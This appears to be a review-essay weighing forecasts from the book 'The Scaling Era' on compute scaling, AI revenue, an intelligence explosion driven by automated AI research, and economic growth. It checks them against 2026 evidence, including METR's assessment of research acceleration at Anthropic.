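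| Year | Chips (H100 equivalents from 2024) | Power | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 25,000 A100s | 10 megawatts | About $500 million |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Billions |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | $1 trillion |

A year earlier, Patel had told Shulman that GPT-4 cost around $50 million. The two figures differ because one is for renting the chips and the other is for buying the cluster. Renting 25,000 chips for 90 days, or 54 million chip-hours, costs $54 million at an illustrative price of a dollar an hour. Buying the cluster at $20,000 a chip, including the servers and building, costs $500 million. Aschenbrenner thought the larger figure was the right one for forecasting, because nobody can rent the world's biggest cluster for three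 months. Someone has to build it first and find other uses for it afterwards.

The 2026 step has turned out to be very close. New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost some $35 billion. But those figures are for a whole site, which a company may divide among several jobs. Training runs have grown much less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That is a doubling each year, well below the trend of 3.5 times a year that Epoch reports since 2020.

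### Whether revenue could pay for the next step

Aschenbrenner estimated that clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars would need about $100 billion a year in AI revenue. He suggested that selling a $100-a-month assistant to a third of Microsoft Office's 300 million subscribers would bring in $120 billion a year. Patel thought this was a lot to ask of so many people. Aschenbrenner replied that the monthly price was worth only a few hours of an office worker's time, and that if AI revenue doubled every six months, it might reach $100 billion by 2026.

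In the semiconductor episode, Jon Y argued that AI would have to become a business the size of smartphones to justify the planned factories, and that even smartphones had not driven growth like this. Dylan Patel replied that revenue lags spending. He said sales in 2025 and 2026 had to justify only the roughly $10 billion spent in 2023 and early 2024, and a striking new model would persuade investors to fund the next cluster before it earned anything. This explains how spending can exceed revenue for a while, but it leaves the industry vulnerable to one disappointing model, and Jon Y said the whole plan was void if GPT-5 failed to impress.

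Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel and Jon Y also argued over the dot-com bubble. Dylan Patel put private investment in AI at $55 to 60 billion so far in 2024, against about $150 billion a year at the peak of the dot-com boom, and saw no reason why the AI boom shouldn't grow larger. He added that debt had paid for much of the 1990s boom, whereas the buyers of AI chips were the most profitable companies in history. Dwarkesh Patel noted that the dot-com firms left behind the cables that the later internet used. But Jon Y said that investment in optical technology collapsed in the early 2000s and had not recovered two decades later.

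GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to a mixed reception, but spending still rose. In March 2026, Dylan Patel put that year's capital spending by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $600 billion, and the total across the supply chain near $1 trillion. The rebuttal about debt has weakened, though. In late 2025, investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the computing it had ordered. Shares in its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave fell, lenders grew nervous, and for about four months suppliers were unwilling to sign new deals with OpenAI. Then OpenAI raised $110 billion, nearly twice what Patel had counted for the whole field in 2024.

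Revenue has so far been the strongest answer to the doubters. Epoch researchers Sevilla and Edelman said in 2025 that AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year and that this revenue was roughly tripling each year. In March 2026 Dylan Patel projected that Anthropic would add $6 billion in revenue a month, or $60 billion by the end of the year. Serving those customers would take about $40 billion of computing, which leaves a margin before research and training. He faulted Anthropic for having ordered too little computing. In August, a study of Anthropic's expansion on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. A lack of money has delayed individual companies for months at a time, while shortages of chip packaging, then power, and now chips and memory have delayed the whole industry.

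### Whether growth must slow by 2030

Patel told Bankless that fourfold annual growth in compute must end by 2028, or 2030 at the latest, because the industry would run out of energy, advanced chip capacity and available share of GDP. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown five times a year since 2020 and expects the trend to continue through 2030. But its researchers Sevilla and Edelman thought growth might already be slowing, towards 2.5 or 3 times a year, because part of it had come from longer training runs. A company that trains for more than about six months falls behind rivals who start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, and says that compute could grow more slowly after 2027.

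The largest training run with a public estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is almost exactly what growth of four times a year from GPT-4 would give. The lack of a larger known run since then could reflect slower growth or just secrecy.

The figures on chip supply support Dylan Patel's view. He expected America to add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and his ceiling for the whole world in 2030 is 200 gigawatts a year. Going from the first figure to the second means growth of 1.8 times a year, and more efficient chips might raise the growth in compute to between 2 and 2.5 times a year. One laboratory can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But going from an eighth of the supply to half would only multiply a company's compute by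 four, which equals one year of growth on the old trend, and the company could do that only once.

The cost of a single site supports the same conclusion. Epoch finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would grow from 1.1 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to about 31 gigawatts four years later, well under Aschenbrenner's 100. At $32 to 50 billion a gigawatt, a 31-gigawatt site would still cost $1 trillion or more, around 1 per cent of the world's annual output.

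Patel's window therefore looks about right for the end of fourfold growth, although "run out" is too strong, since compute would keep growing, only more slowly. If compute tripled each year from Grok 4's level, it would reach Kaplan's 10^29 in the spring of 2030. If it grew 2.5 times a year, it would get there a year later. It would reach his higher figure, 10^30, in 2032 or 2033.

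## Automated research, an intelligence explosion and economic growth

Growth in compute will probably slow around 2030, but AI could keep improving quickly if AI systems did the research themselves. The Explosion chapter of *The Scaling Era* covers the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further. The Impact chapter covers AI's effect on the economy. Forecasts of both depend on what happens when intelligence becomes abundant but the other inputs to research and business remain limited.

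### Shulman's feedback loop

Shulman set out the argument to Patel in June 2023, beginning with the history of computer chips. Over the period he considered, computing power per dollar rose about a millionfold, while the research workforce grew 18-fold. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold increase is about 4.2, so each doubling of the workforce yielded nearly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Shulman therefore drew the opposite conclusion to people who think progress must peter out because each improvement takes more work than the last.

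In that history, better chips did not produce more engineers. If AI can do the engineers' work, each doubling of chip performance also doubles the labour available for the next one, because twice the computing power can run twice as many AI workers.

On Shulman's figures, each doubling takes 2^(1/4.8), or 1.16, times as much work as the one before. Twice as many workers finish that in 1.16 / 2 = 0.58 of the time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes seven months and the third four. The whole series adds up to a finite time:

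1 + 0.58 + 0.58² + 0.58³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 2.4

So infinitely many doublings would fit into 2.4 years. Real chips and software would reach physical limits long before that, as Shulman expected.

The result depends heavily on how many times performance doubles when research labour doubles, a number economists call r. For AI software, Shulman guessed that each doubling of performance takes 25 to 35 per cent more effort than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites lower estimates of r than his guess implies, between 1.2 and 1.9 across three fields of AI research.

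| Case | r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Whole series, relative to the first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip history | 4.8 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| Shulman's guess for software | 2.3 to 3.1 | 0.63 to 0.68 | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| High 2026 estimate | 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| Low 2026 estimate | 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 |
| Break-even | 1.0 | 1.00 | No limit |

Even the low estimate implies an intelligence explosion, though a much slower one. If the value is below 1.0, each doubling takes longer than the last and the feedback loop fades out.

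The calculation rests on several assumptions that could fail. It assumes that AI can do all of the research, and that twice as many workers get twice as much done. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for a smaller gain from adding workers, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. The calculation also assumes that research keeps getting harder at the same slow rate, and that labour is the only input that matters. Shulman said that any other necessary input would eventually become the bottleneck.

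He expected software to lead because better software can immediately make better use of every chip a company already owns, while a new chip design improves only the chips made afterwards, and the first of those take months to arrive.

Shulman also thought the loop would start well before AI matched people at everything. AI that raises researchers' output by 50 or 100 per cent might start an intelligence explosion, whereas a fax machine that makes office workers 0.1 per cent more productive would not. In his example, the time it takes software efficiency to double falls from eight months to four. Fairly weak systems could achieve this because they are cheap to run. A laboratory can run a system thousands of times to replace a single worker, or take a majority vote among its answers.

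Shulman argued that by the time AI equals people in every respect, the world is "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". Factories make tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. If each chip could do the work of 40 existing researchers, by working around the clock at the level of the best experts, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

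### Whether compute or people would hold research back

Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them. This takes compute, which a company cannot copy the way it copies software. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made this objection to Patel in April 2025, after the book's cutoff. They had worked on forecasting at Epoch AI and had just founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Patel is an investor in Mechanize.

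Besiroglu's evidence was indirect. Traditional software has improved by about 30 per cent a year, roughly in step with hardware, and progress in AI algorithms sped up when AI compute did. New methods tend to come from companies with many chips, and several of the most important, including the transformer design behind current language models, were ways to use more hardware. He added that even if experiments didn't matter, the estimates of returns to research didn't clearly show whether progress would accelerate.

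Patel replied that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, and that OpenAI had beaten Google DeepMind with much less compute. He also cited a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of their compute they would make about a third of their usual progress. If progress varies with a power of compute, the exponent is about 0.32, so a large shortage of compute would slow progress only moderately. As Erdil pointed out, the survey cannot settle the question, because a researcher who is short of compute still learns from everyone else's experiments, and nobody has seen a whole industry lose 97 per cent of its chips.

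In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. In a second model, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute. The data are limited, and the answer depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

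Some tasks may also resist automation. If people must do a tenth of the work, making the rest instantaneous speeds up the whole by at most ten times. *Efficiency vs Capability* therefore treats the human share as shrinking as AI improves, so the question becomes whether automation can outpace the remaining bottlenecks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds indirect evidence that it could if it moves quickly enough.

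Patel had raised a version of this with Shulman, suggesting that a few people like Sutskever were responsible for most breakthroughs and that coding tools barely helped with their daily work. Shulman accepted that some researchers are worth more than ten average ones, but pointed out that machine learning also involves a lot of engineering and trial and error. He conceded that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the gains will come only once AI can do the whole job.

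### From better AI to economic growth

Cowen's objection applies even if very capable AI arrives. In 2024 he told Patel that AI would add something like half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 35 years, that would leave the economy about 19 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, though few people would notice the difference in any one year.

Cowen roughly estimated that government, health care, education and non-profit organizations make up half of the American economy, and he expected them to take about 30 years to adapt. Rapid growth elsewhere also runs into cost disease, in which rising wages in productive industries force slower ones to pay more for the same work. Patel objected that AI could supply workers to the slow industries too, with a thousand times as many in every barbershop. Cowen replied that other constraints would then matter more, including energy,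 regulation and people who don't want their world to change. A drug that once took 20 years might take ten, but it would still have to go through clinical trials. He said that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water for reasons other than a lack of intelligence.

Patel pointed out that China had grown by 10 per cent a year for decades. Cowen answered that it had started from about $200 a head and was catching up with richer countries. He was less convincing on population. He doubted that doubling the world's labour force would noticeably raise growth, yet agreed that a world with a tenth of the people could not sustain today's economy. He argued that shrinking does harm that growing does not reverse, as when a company collapses after cutting too far, but this does little to explain why extra workers would add so little.

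Erdil and Besiroglu reject Shulman's software-led explosion but are much more optimistic than Cowen about growth. They think the economy could grow by more than 30 per cent a year, which would double it in under three years. Besiroglu compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", even though farming, transport, finance and cities all changed at the same time. Erdil finds the feedback loop far more plausible if chips, factories and real-world data grow along with software. Shulman also expected factory growth to follow. He estimated that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it switched to making them. Until then, he thought, AI could direct human workers through headsets.

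Sevilla and Edelman fall between these positions. They thought economic growth might rise from about 2 per cent a year to 4 per cent by 2030, and to 10 per cent with AI that can do all cognitive work, perhaps around 2035. Sevilla doubted that growth could go much higher without robots, because Americans spend only about 30 per cent of their working time on tasks they can do remotely. Both expected growth of at least 30 per cent a year if machines did every job.

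By mid-2025, Patel had a different reason for caution. He told Bankless that he had spent about a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and still needed people for all three. A model might do such a job at five out of ten, but it could not improve over months of feedback as an employee does. Giving it a longer record of past work takes much more computation, which roughly quadruples in the standard design when the text doubles in length. Patel thought this inability to learn on the job explained why OpenAI earned about $10 billion a year when the world pays some $60 trillion in wages. He thought companies would readily hire AI that could learn this way, though many people blame slow-moving managers for the gap.

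Revenue has grown quickly since then, but the gap remains enormous. Dylan Patel expected Anthropic to add $60 billion during 2026, which is a thousandth of the world's wage bill.

### How much of Google's code AI wrote

Patel and Leech write in The Scaling Era, "At Google, LLMs now complete 50 percent of code characters." On the book's Goodreads page, Mozūras calls this a misrepresentation because Google's text also mentions an acceptance rate of 37 per cent. Leech took him to mean that engineers kept only 37 per cent of the AI's half, or about 18 per cent of all code. Leech replied that Google's sentence is unclear but that the graph beside it supports the book.

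Leech is right about the 37 per cent. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) defines the acceptance rate as the share of displayed suggestions that engineers accept. The 50 per cent already includes only characters from accepted suggestions, so multiplying it by the acceptance rate discounts the rejected ones twice. The two measures can differ widely. An earlier Google Research post, *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022), reported that engineers accepted 25 per cent of suggestions when AI supplied only 2.6 per cent of new code.

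However, the 50 per cent excludes code that engineers copied and pasted, a qualification the book's line omits. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2025 AI completion supplied 70.6 per cent of characters when pasted text was excluded, but 28.7 per cent when most of it was included. These figures imply that pasted text made up nearly 60 per cent of the larger total. If engineers pasted at the same rate in 2024, AI's share that year was about 20 per cent with pasted text included, close to the figure Leech attributed to Mozūras but for a different reason.

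The share of characters also does not translate directly into productivity. Tabachnyk and colleagues found that engineers who started using another tool, which edits code on request, submitted 17.5 per cent more changes a month, but the time they spent actively coding each change did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

### What the evidence of 2026 supports

The forecasts lead to different expectations about what should happen next.

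| Forecaster | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 2023 | Each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last | Research stops accelerating while AI takes over more of it |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025 | Compute for experiments limits research; explosive growth comes through broad automation | Research keeps accelerating with little extra compute for experiments |
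| Cowen, 2024 | About half a point of extra growth a year | Several years of much faster growth in rich countries |
| Patel, 2025 | AI earns little beside wages until it learns on the job | Companies replace many workers with models that still can't |

AI's share of coding has kept rising. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* puts the 2024 share at 25 per cent. Google reported 50 per cent for code completion in June 2024, so the 25 per cent must be a different measure. Research output may have grown by much less. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that tests AI systems, reports that easier coding lets a product team test more ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked the capability of its models as well as lines of code and numbers of experiments.

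METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement of research speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

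Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Even so, the reported speed-up is a serious problem for Erdil, who told Patel in 2025 that he saw no such acceleration in the data.

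Cotra, one of the book's guests, argues that researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons that if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research labour and experiments contribute equally to algorithms, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

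On these figures, AI research has passed the point at which Shulman expected the loop to begin. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* had judged the gains still too small to sustain an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

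A newer version of the compute objection concerns the compute used for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but a company can also run more experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had good reason to increase its experiment compute as its researchers became more productive, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the formula it uses, the pace of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. Tripling the pace would take 7.4 times as much labour if experiment compute stayed the same, but 4.2 times as much if it doubled.

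Another year of data should help separate the two accounts. Cotra reasons that AI's contribution must keep growing even to sustain a doubled pace, so a constant speed-up would suggest a weak feedback loop. A rise to three or four times the old pace, without a matching jump in experiment compute, would favour Shulman's account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR has so far seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns.

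METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and Lorica thinks it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work. Some parts of research may therefore remain hard to automate, but that would be compatible with Shulman's account, in which cheap and flawed systems start the loop.

Outside the laboratories, AI revenue is still tiny compared with wages, which fits Patel's prediction. It is too early to settle the dispute over growth using national figures, because neither Cowen's forecast of half a percentage point nor Sevilla and Edelman's of 4 per cent by 2030 requires a visible jump in 2026.
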